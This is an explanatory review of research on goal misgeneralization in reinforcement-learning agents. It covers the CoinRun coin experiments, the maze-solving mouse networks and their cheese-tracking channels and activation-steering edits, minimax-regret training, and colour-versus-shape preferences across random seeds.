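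The extra 100,000 training steps were enough to turn an agent that had learned to run right into one that often pursues coins. That is one two-thousandth of the 200 million steps that the standard agent trained for, so most of the skill of getting around a level must have carried over. An agent that ignores the coin can therefore have abilities that would serve a coin-seeking agent well, whether or not it has an internal target that a retargeting edit could change.

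Another approach is to choose better training levels from the start. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The standard one maximises average reward over levels. The other minimises worst-case expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets.

Suppose the coin lies away from the end in one level out of 100. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 1% of the average reward, so training that gets close to the best average can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. But the agent's regret on that one level is large, so an objective based on the worst case penalises it. The paper proves more generally that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret.

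In experiments on small grid worlds, not CoinRun, existing methods that pick training levels by regret were more robust to goal misgeneralization than random selection, though they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. But if the coin lies at the end of every level the trainer can generate, as in the original CoinRun, an agent that just runs right does as well as one that seeks the coin, so no choice among those levels will reveal the mistake.

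## Moving the cheese in a maze

The CoinRun agent ignored the coin almost completely. The 15 maze-running mice that Langosco and colleagues trained were less consistent. The one trained with its cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, but most of the others sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes didn't.

### Fifteen training regions

The 15 networks are numbered from 1 to 15. During training, the cheese for network *n* was on a random open square in the top-right *n* × *n* squares of the maze. The mazes fit on a 25 by 25 grid and have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

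Langosco and colleagues then tested the mice with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The mice did better when the cheese had appeared in a larger region during training, but they still used location as a stand-in for the cheese unless that region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because heading for the corner is an unreliable way to earn reward when the cheese's position varies.

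Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the same networks. Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Even network 15 sometimes skipped the cheese and went to the corner, according to a team member's comment under a forum post by Peli Grietzer. That network's training was close to the test, because many of the mazes are much smaller than 25 × 25 and a 15 × 15 region often covers the whole maze.

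### The choice at the decision square

Mini and colleagues focused on network 5. They ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge and the mouse must choose between them. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239.

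The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It had to leave the route to the corner to get there, so it probably didn't do so by accident, the way the CoinRun agent often reached the coin. Network 5 clearly uses the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict which mazes those would be. They started with eleven measurements of each maze, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Six of these predicted the outcome better than always guessing "reaches the cheese", and three of the six kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. They put those three into a logistic regression, a formula for the log-odds that the mouse reaches the cheese:

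log-odds = 1.355 − 1.405·A − 0.577·B − 0.516·C

Here A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, B is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three coefficients are negative, so a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of the coefficients are unreliable and put more weight on the signs.

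They fitted the formula on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, and also tried leaving out each distance in turn:

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| A, B and C | 82.4% |
| B and C | 75.9% |
| A and C | 81.9% |
| A and B | 81.7% |

The three distances remove a little over a third of the baseline's errors. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals depending on the maze. The accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because distances would also help predict the behavior of a mouse with one fixed trade-off between cheese and corner.

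Suppose the cheese is worth 10 to a mouse and the corner 9, and each step multiplies the value by 0.999, the discount Langosco and colleagues used in training. The mouse would choose the cheese unless it was more than 105 steps farther away than the corner. So a mouse with this discount would care very little about distance, unless the cheese and the corner were worth almost exactly the same to it. It would also measure distance only in steps, since steps delay the reward. But the most useful distance in the regression is A, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, which is not a number of steps.

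Peli suggests a simple utility function that might explain this. The mouse would gain a little utility on every turn, and more the closer it is to the corner. Cheese would add a constant amount, and the mouse wouldn't know that eating it ends the episode. A detour to cheese near the corner would then lose the mouse little utility. Peli doubts that such a function would match the mouse's behaviour in detail, but thinks it deserves a fair test.

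Peli leans towards shard theory, which says that a trained network's decisions come from a combination of learned heuristics whose influence depends on the situation. In training, the cheese, the decision square and the corner were nearly always close together. A heuristic for turning towards cheese might therefore have less influence the farther apart they are.

### Does the mouse respond to cheese that looks close?

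The distance C is a test of whether the mouse responds to how near the cheese looks as well as to how far it has to walk. In their main text, Mini and colleagues say that C predicts behaviour even after controlling for B, and that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

The evidence for the claim about C is thin. B and C have a correlation of 0.886, so it's hard to separate their effects. Leaving out C lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and on a second batch of 10,000 runs it didn't lower accuracy at all. Mini and colleagues also fitted the same regression to networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients of A and B were negative for all 13 networks. The coefficient of C was negative for nine, zero for three and slightly positive for one. They are more cautious in their appendix than in the main text, and Peli has low confidence in the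 claim about C.

The evidence for B is stronger because the researchers also changed it directly. They edited mazes to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same, and the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first step towards the cheese, which isn't affected by mistakes later on the path. The mouse samples each move from a probability distribution, so a longer path gives it more chances to go wrong. If it stays on course with probability 0.99 at each step, it completes a 10-step path 90% of the time and a 40-step path only 67% of the time. The regression counts cheese reached, so it mixes this effect with any change in how strongly the mouse tends to head for the cheese. Similar edits for C were harder to make and gave mixed results.

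### What moving the cheese changes

In the corridor, the cheese's position only determined the target location. For network 5 it also affects whether the mouse goes for the cheese at all. If *c* is the cheese's square and *k* is the corner, the mouse behaves roughly like this:

target = *c* if the maze makes the cheese attractive enough, and *k* otherwise.

Moving the cheese changes *c*, but it usually also changes how attractive the cheese is, which confounds the experiment. Suppose the cheese is four steps down a side passage and the mouse turns off to get it. When the experimenter moves the cheese 30 steps down the passage, the mouse walks on to the corner. As with the coin in CoinRun, the mouse's path doesn't show whether it failed to register the new position or registered it and headed for the corner anyway. Activation edits on the same network can help because they change the cheese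 signal without moving the cheese.

Both descriptions of the corridor agent also fit network 5, but each has to become more complicated. The fixed-goal description needs a reward function that covers both the cheese and the corner, and makes cheese worth less when it is far from the corner. The changing-goal description needs a reading rule that sometimes returns the cheese's square and sometimes the corner's. Under either description, the corridor agent's target could always be cheese, with only its location changing, but in network 5 the scene also influences whether the mouse pursues the cheese or the corner.

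Even the top-right corner is partly a scene cue, because the mazes vary in size. The corner square isn't always in the same place in the picture, so the mouse has to find it.

Changing the walls while leaving the cheese in place could separate the two effects, because it changes how attractive the cheese is without changing its position. The hand-edited mazes come close to this. The reverse is to move the cheese while keeping A, B and C the same. That would be harder to arrange, and something else about the new square might matter, since the regression still gets more than one maze in six wrong.

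The mouse may not keep the same goal throughout an episode. If nearby cheese attracts it more than distant cheese, it could set off for the corner, pass close to the cheese, and change course. Peli weakly suspects that the mouse's priorities shift this way as it moves. Statistics gathered only at decision squares can't settle this, because they fit both a mouse whose goal changes and one with stable but rather odd preferences. Peli suggests looking at the mouse's action probabilities at every square of a maze.

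### Scoring a path as goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues tried their formal test of goal misgeneralization on a 20 by 20 gridworld, a simple maze of squares. The test compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent pursues a goal and one in which a device follows fixed rules. They scripted the paths instead of taking them from a trained network.

For the goal-directed explanation, they listed every accessible square as a possible goal, plus "wherever the goal cell is in this episode", and gave each goal the same prior probability. They assumed that an agent usually takes the best step towards its goal and otherwise takes a random step, and they averaged over all possible rates of random steps. Their device detects only the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each.

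They scored four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number in the second or third column means that the explanation makes the path more probable:

| Path | −log probability, goal-directed | −log probability, device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal cell in its usual place, and the path goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal cell moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
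| Goal cell moved, path goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test identifies the incompetent path, as Langosco and colleagues intended. But under this test, the path that follows the goal cell and the path that ignores it both look like the work of an agent. The second counts as goal misgeneralization because its reward is low.

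The test can also estimate which goal the agent has, but one path often isn't enough. If the goal cell is in square 47 and the agent walks there, "square 47" and "wherever the goal cell is" explain the path equally well. Seeing the agent reach the goal cell in several different places would favour the second explanation, because no single square accounts for all of those paths.

The test can't separate the two descriptions any further, because its list of goals has a single entry, "wherever the goal cell is", for both a fixed desire for the goal cell and a rule for picking a new target square in each episode. The list also has no entry for a mouse like network 5, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The test would probably score each of that mouse's direct paths as goal-directed, since some square on the list explains each one, but no single goal would explain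 them all. Langosco and colleagues say the test is hard to use in large environments, where the computation quickly becomes intractable and it's difficult to choose a sensible list of goals.

### Training on the mazes where the mouse does worst

One way to address the confound is to train a mouse that goes to the cheese wherever it is. Moving the cheese would then change only the mouse's target location. A commenter under Peli's post predicted that a slightly better training process, such as one with 25 possible cheese squares scattered over the whole maze, would produce such a mouse. A team member replied that most slight changes probably wouldn't be enough, but that this one had a good chance of getting closer to that result.

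*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has the most direct evidence. Its version of the task uses a 13 by 13 grid with random walls, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In a small share α of the training mazes, the cheese is in a random place instead. The paper compares ordinary training, which samples mazes from this mix, with training in which an adversary picks mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible.

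If the cheese is 10 steps away, the best possible reward is 0.999⁹, or about 0.991. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese has no regret, while one that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is 0.991. The adversary therefore keeps finding mazes with the cheese away from the corner as long as the mouse ignores the cheese.

In most of the experiments, the adversary doesn't choose where to put the cheese. The simpler kind of adversary saves the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the mouse on them again. The more advanced kind also makes altered copies, adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting square, but leaves the cheese where it was.

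With ordinary training, the mouse still went to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this when only 1% did. The best method combined the altered copies with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward, and it worked at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000. In practice, a trainer usually has to estimate this reward, and the methods that did so were less robust.

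When α was 0, these adversaries had nothing to save or copy. Another variant, which let the adversary move the cheese to a random square, worked even then. With this variant, the trainer doesn't need the original mazes to include the right cases, but does need to be able to build mazes with the cheese elsewhere and reward the mouse correctly in them.

It also matters that the adversary looks for regret and not just low reward. When the researchers had it look for low reward, it mostly found mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up around 80% of its collection for most values of α, compared with about 18% for ordinary corner mazes. The mice learned almost nothing, even about mazes with the cheese in the corner. An impossible maze has no regret, because the mouse gets 0 reward and the best possible reward is also 0.

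These mice could locate the cheese more easily than network 5 could, because their input was a grid with a separate layer marking the cheese's square, whereas network 5 had to find the cheese in a 64 by 64 pixel picture. The researchers kept the walls and the starting square fixed and tried the cheese in 122 different places. The stronger methods succeeded in more of them, but some mice still failed when the cheese was in certain positions. Moving the cheese to one of those positions can still change whether such a mouse goes for the cheese at all.

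## Editing the cheese signal inside the maze network

To learn whether network 5 registers the cheese it walks past, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. By that point, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers called channels. Each channel is 16 by 16, so the layer holds 32,768 activations.

Each channel is still a rough map of the maze. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so each activation depends mainly on the part of the picture around its position. Cheese at the left of the maze, for example, mostly affects activations at the left of each channel. Each activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide and high on the 25 by 25 game grid.

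### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Looking through the channels, Peli Grietzer found that channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse pursued cheese a little less strongly in dozens of mazes and otherwise behaved as before. The team then moved the cheese around a maze and found ten more channels that followed it.

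Channel 55 marks the cheese in different parts of the maze, so the mouse probably registers much of the cheese it walks past. But a channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, and it can carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested for both possibilities by replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from an unrelated maze.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, swapping in channels from another maze with its cheese in the same place should change nothing. Swapping them in from a maze with its cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if its own cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

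The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice, mostly through the cheese's position. The 11% means they also carry other information that affects the choice. The 40% is harder to interpret, because a swap can move the cheese signal without giving the mouse a reason to change its first step. When the swapped-in cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to it. When it was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead, as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner.

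Mini and colleagues also ran a control with eleven other channels, chosen at random. For each of 30 mazes, they measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all the open squares:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels show a larger effect when the cheese's position differs, as the team predicted. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese's position is the same. On this measure, replacing these channels without changing the cheese's position disturbs the mouse more than replacing random channels does, although under the hypothesis it should hardly disturb the mouse at all.

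The team said these results were somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suspect that the channels they chose for visibly responding to the cheese also have a large influence on behaviour in general. A comparison of two single channels in Mini and colleagues' original forum post is consistent with this. Replacing channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52, which they picked at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

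The averages are also a poor measure of whether the mouse changes where it is heading. At most squares in a maze, the mouse has no real choice between going toward the cheese and going toward the corner, so a complete reversal at the one fork that matters barely changes the average. A commenter under the post suggested measuring where the mouse spends its time instead. The 40% and 11% figures avoid this problem, but Mini and colleagues give no random-channel control for them.

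### Overwriting one activation

The team next edited channel 55 by hand. They chose a spot in the maze, set the activation that covers it, one of 32,768, to +5.5, and let the network finish its computation as usual. They repeated the edit at every step. The mouse often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

They had also tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze. In another version, they set the whole channel to a typical negative value except at the chosen spot. This redirected the mouse about equally well and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because it erased the real cheese's mark. With the simpler edit, channel 55 marks both the chosen spot and the real cheese, and the other ten channels still mark only the real cheese.

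In the first maze the team tried, the edit reliably steered the mouse to spots in the top half but less reliably to spots in the bottom half. One of three randomly generated mazes was hardly steerable at all. When a commenter asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes, a team member guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, using about eleven edited activations, but had not measured the rates.

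For the paper, the team measured this more carefully. Suppose the shortest path from the start to a target square takes *t* steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step from the square sᵢ on that path. Their score, the normalized path probability, is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. If a path has two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the mouse walks it directly 36% of the time, and the score is √0.36, or 0.6. Taking the root keeps a long path from scoring worse just for being long.

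The retargetability heatmaps cover 100 mazes with the cheese removed. Each open square is coloured by the score of the path to it when the edit is aimed at that square. Editing channel 55 raised the scores above the unedited network's, and editing all eleven channels (by +1.0 each) raised them a little more. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven.

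A mouse with a score of 0.647 on a ten-step path has about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking it without a stray step. A score of 0.695 doubles the chance to about 2.6%. Standing still for a turn counts as a stray step, so a mouse that strays may still arrive later.

A path can also score fairly high even if the mouse usually takes a wrong turn on it. Suppose a ten-step path has nine steps that the mouse takes with probability 0.99, and one fork where it takes the correct branch only 5% of the time. The path scores 0.73, above both averages, although the mouse nearly always goes the wrong way. Squares near the route to the top right also score well without any edit, because the unedited mouse already heads there. The most useful way to judge an edit is therefore to compare the edited and unedited scores for the same square. On average, the edit raised the score at every distance from the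 route to the corner, but squares farther from the route scored lower.

Maze size also matters, though the reports seem to conflict on how. The paper's scores fall as mazes get larger, while the forum post suggests that larger mazes are easier to steer in. Both could be true, because nearly every square in a small maze lies close to the mouse's usual route, so scores are high even without an edit and editing can raise them only a little.

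### Why real cheese works better

Placing real cheese on a square, without editing the network, raised the scores more than any edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must also have cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels, since otherwise the edits would probably have worked as well as the cheese.

This is plausible, because the team found the channels by eye and could easily have missed some. But the gap could also exist because the edits are crude. Real cheese produces a different pattern of values around its position in each channel, while the edit puts the same number into one cell of each channel. Such activations never occurred in training. A fairer comparison would copy the eleven channels from a maze that has cheese on the target square. If real cheese still worked better than the copied channels, the case for other mechanisms would be stronger.

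Editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the team made the channel 55 edits stronger. So the cheese signal seems to be spread over several channels, whereas the corridor agent held its goal signal in a single variable. Overwriting one copy in the maze network leaves the others in place, so a failed redirection may mean only that the edit missed some of them.

### Subtracting the cheese

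Another kind of edit needs no knowledge of the channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

The cheese vector has 32,768 numbers, one for each activation in the layer. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting it from the activations at every later step in the same maze greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding the vector had almost no effect. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the vector isn't just due to damaging the network.

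At the starting square the result is trivial, because subtracting the difference from the activations with cheese gives exactly the activations without cheese. The team points out that this no longer holds once the mouse has moved, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. But the error may be small. In a convolutional network, the activations around the cheese should depend little on a mouse that is far away, so for much of the walk the subtraction should come close to removing the cheese from the network's representation of the maze.

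Grietzer proposed a similar reading at the time, that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the picture. This would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since a stronger signal would have little effect on a network that already detects the cheese.

His idea makes two predictions the team could check. One is that the vector should work in any maze with the cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. As predicted, the vector from maze 0 (the team numbers mazes by the random seed that generates them) also made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has its cheese on the same square. It did nothing in maze 3. From a number of such examples, the team judged that a vector transfers only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Two squares is only slightly more than the width of one activation, so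 the vector seems to be tied to a place on the map.

The other prediction is that a mouse with the vector subtracted will behave exactly like a mouse in a maze without cheese. In mazes 0 and 12 it did, at every square. In maze 7 and a few others it behaved differently. The paper's appendix concludes that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the subtraction does, but "not the whole story". The forum post had put more weight on the exceptions, and said that the subtraction doesn't make the mouse act as if it can't see the cheese.

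The evidence comes mostly from a handful of mazes that the team looked at individually, so it isn't clear how common the exceptions are. One possible source is the interaction between mouse and cheese when they are close together, which makes the subtraction inexact. A useful check would be whether the differences in mazes like maze 7 cluster around the cheese.

Another commenter thought the hiding explanation was almost certainly right and proposed trying the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting at the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture, and subtracting at later layers should have the same effect as long as the network is still identifying what is in the picture. The layer at which the subtraction stops working would then show where the network has started to plan its moves. Nobody in the thread reported trying this.

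If the hiding explanation is mostly right, subtracting the vector is closer to taking the cheese out of the maze than to changing what the mouse wants. The mouse goes to the corner, as it would in an empty maze, which is consistent with both descriptions of its goal. This also weakens the team's broader conjecture that one could change properties like honesty in a trained model by the same method, comparing its activations on two inputs and adding or subtracting the difference. Removing the cheese signal shows that arithmetic on activations can have a precise effect, but it's poor evidence that it can change a model's values. The team acknowledged that the method might be "mostly a neat trick" that works where one obvious feature drives the decision.

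Alex Turner, who supervised the project, tested whether the edit worked only on network 5. Before looking, he gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least 7 of the other 14 networks. It worked on every network that ever leaves its route for cheese, although the result was less clean for network 14 and ambiguous for network 2, because that mouse rarely goes for cheese. Network 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress.

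### Adding a path to the corner

Turner also made a vector for the top-right corner, which attracts the mouse too. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to this corner when the maze's highest reachable square on that side is closer to the extreme corner of the picture. So Turner took a maze, opened a corridor to the extreme corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. As before, the mouse was at the start in both runs.

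Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in some mazes where the unedited mouse settles in a dead end on the right-hand side. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect.

At half strength, the vector had little effect. At five times normal strength, it had about the same effect as at normal strength, but at twenty times it pushed the mouse down and left. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes.

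Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the vector raises it, which would make the vector something like a motivation. A simpler possibility, similar to the hiding explanation, is that the vector adds the corridor to the network's representation of the maze. At the starting square, adding the vector to the original activations gives exactly the activations for the maze with the corridor. The mouse might then head for the corner because the network represents a path there.

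This would also explain the asymmetry between the two vectors, which Turner said he couldn't account for. Adding cheese to a maze that already has it changes little, as does subtracting a corridor from a maze without one. The large effects come only from removing cheese that is there and adding a corridor that isn't, which change what the network detects.

The transfers between mazes fit fairly well with the idea that the vector marks a place on the map. A vector from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28 the mouse went up and then right without quite reaching the corner. But when Turner added the vector from the tiny maze 1 to the much larger maze 60, the mouse went to the middle. The program that draws the mazes pads small ones with walls on all sides, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze is near the middle of the picture. A vector that marks a place would draw the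 mouse there, but one that made it favor corners in general should have sent it to the corner of maze 60.

The two vectors also work together. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. The team was surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other, but there is less reason to expect interference if each one mostly changes a different region of the map, at least when the cheese is far from the corner.

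### Is channel 55 a belief or a motivation?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". CatGoddess, commenting on their post, asked why they didn't call it the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should change the mouse's model of where the cheese is, so a channel whose activations move with the cheese is at least as likely to be part of that model as part of its motivations.

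Grietzer answered that the channels aren't interchangeable. He thinks each one triggers its own version of cheese-seeking. Channels 42 and 88, for example, both mark the cheese, but each seems to start a computation that encourages pursuing it under slightly different conditions. The evidence is that editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing 55, while editing 42 mainly affects certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team also used a method that attributes the network's output to its activations, and found evidence that later layers use 42 and 55 in very different ways.

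Turner added that he counts changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is as part of changing its motivation. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean, roughly, a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place in the maze, and that place tracks the cheese's location when there is cheese. Channel 55 is an input to such a part. He expects every motivation to reduce to operations that don't look like motivation on their own, and thinks people will find this odd the first few times they see it.

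CatGoddess agreed about the reduction, and that editing the mouse's belief about the cheese redirects it, but objected that editing beliefs doesn't give control that scales. If an agent is clever enough and its plans are complicated enough, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would produce a given behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. CatGoddess would reserve the word "values" for some other part of the agent that might allow that kind of control. The classic example is a utility function, though a trained network might not have one.

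Turner mostly accepted this. He didn't think redirecting an agent from inside would be a practical way to control artificial general intelligence, and said he cared more about learning how training shapes motivation.

Both sides agree about what the edit does to the mouse, but part of the dispute is over whether "motivation" should include the perceptual signal that feeds it. CatGoddess's point about scaling is more substantial. The maze makes belief edits look unusually good because the only thing the mouse does with a cheese position is walk towards it. The network also has no memory, so it can't learn from arriving at the marked spot and finding nothing there. An agent with memory might stop trusting the signal, and the experimenter would need to keep a set of false beliefs consistent.

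Marking a distant square in all of the channels usually doesn't send the mouse there, as it should if the channels held the mouse's chosen destination. The mouse ignores a false mark in the bottom-right corner, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the top right. This suggests that the mark isn't yet a decision, and that the network weighs it against the pull of the top-right corner somewhere after this layer.

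That fits CatGoddess's description better than the view that the channels contain a finished command. But it also fits Grietzer's, if each channel marks a possible place to go and later layers select among them. In that case, a mark in channel 55 is close to one of Millikan's two-sided states, which both describe a situation and direct action. The difference is that how strongly the mark attracts the agent depends on the rest of the maze. Network 5 doesn't use the cheese's position for anything else that could separate the two roles.

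### Channels that push the mouse up or right

If the network still represents the cheese's position halfway through, the wrong turn towards the corner must come from later processing. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines everything to choose an action.

The experiment compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the path to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations, which are high only around the mouse's position, add up to 36.7 when the path goes up and 1.9 when it goes right. In other mazes, high totals also coincided with the mouse having to go up. The channel marks a direction to move in rather than a place on the map, as channel 55 does.

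The next test used 25 by 25 mazes with the mouse at a decision square and a channel total above 30. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region, and 1,000 with it elsewhere, the results were as follows:

| Percentage of mazes | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes up, towards the cheese | 99.5 | 34.7 |
| Mouse goes up, towards the corner | 0.2 | 60.4 |
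| Mouse doesn't go up, though the cheese is up | 0 | 4.4 |
| Mouse doesn't go up, and the corner is up | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the cheese is in the training region, a high total almost always means that the cheese is up. When it is elsewhere, the cheese is up in only about 39% of high-total cases, but the mouse still goes up in 95%. So the last layers treat the signal the same way in both kinds of maze, but following it leads to the cheese less often in the second kind. Part of the contrast may arise because decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, which the post didn't control for. Channel 73 gives nearly the same results for going right.

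The post tests whether the channel causes the mouse to go up by setting it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. It succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes where it had failed before the change, and failed in 3.5% where it had succeeded, both as shares of all 1,000.

This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but weaker evidence that the mouse's mistaken goal is encoded there. When the cheese is at the bottom right, the mouse seldom needs to go up, so weakening any upward push should help it. The same edit would probably hurt it in mazes where the cheese is at the top. The post claims only that the push is usually harmful in this set of mazes.

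The post's hypothesis is that many such components each push for a direction, some for the path leading to the cheese and others for the path leading to the corner. The final layers add up these pushes, and the stronger total determines which way the mouse goes. A commenter noted that this is essentially what shard theory proposes. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the components respond to the path to the corner at all. The writer guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese, and reached full reward before completely losing the earlier habit.

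The network seems to have made at least some of the choice between cheese and corner by the last convolutional layer. A high total in channel 121 means "up" whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so the channel doesn't show which of them the mouse is pursuing. An experimenter who edits it can make the mouse turn, but would have to supply a new direction at every fork to bring it to a chosen square. After an edit to channel 55, the network finds the way around the walls itself, but the edit may have no effect on the mouse's route, just as the cheese sometimes has none.

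## Mazes with two objects: which feature marks the target

Moving the cheese shows whether a mouse uses the cheese's position, but not how the mouse recognises cheese. Cheese has a colour and a shape, and a mouse trained only on cheese earns the same reward by looking for either. To find out which one it uses, an experimenter has to offer it two objects, one with the cheese's colour and the other with its shape.

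### A red line or a yellow gem

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it in a random place in every training maze, so that no location predicted the reward. The test mazes instead contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

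Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. The mouse has misgeneralized if it was meant to collect lines, but has done well if it was meant to collect yellow things. The training reward is consistent with both goals. In CoinRun, the reward function still applied when the coin was moved, but here no reward had ever applied to a red line or a yellow gem.

A good part of the 89% may also come from the gem being easier to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 that the network receives often deletes the objects. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. A mouse with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would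 choose the gem 65% of the time, because 50% + ½ × (80% − 50%) = 65%. The real mouse chose the gem more often than that, so it probably had some preference for it.

### The same training with another random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a more controlled version of the test. Every maze was 5 by 5 with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, so a yellow gem was exactly the same colour as a yellow line. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

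They used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training mazes. Each agent ran through the same 1,000 test mazes. A mouse heading for one object steps on an invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and still navigated well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. So whether an agent seemed to choose by shape or by colour depended only on the random seed.

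### What the network receives as yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how a picture reaches the network, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green and no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and training gives it no reason to favour one. On a black background, the objects look like this:

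| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. To this agent, a green line looks identical to its training target. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line.

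If agents choose between objects by colour channel, those that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. They conclude that the apparent preference for shape comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

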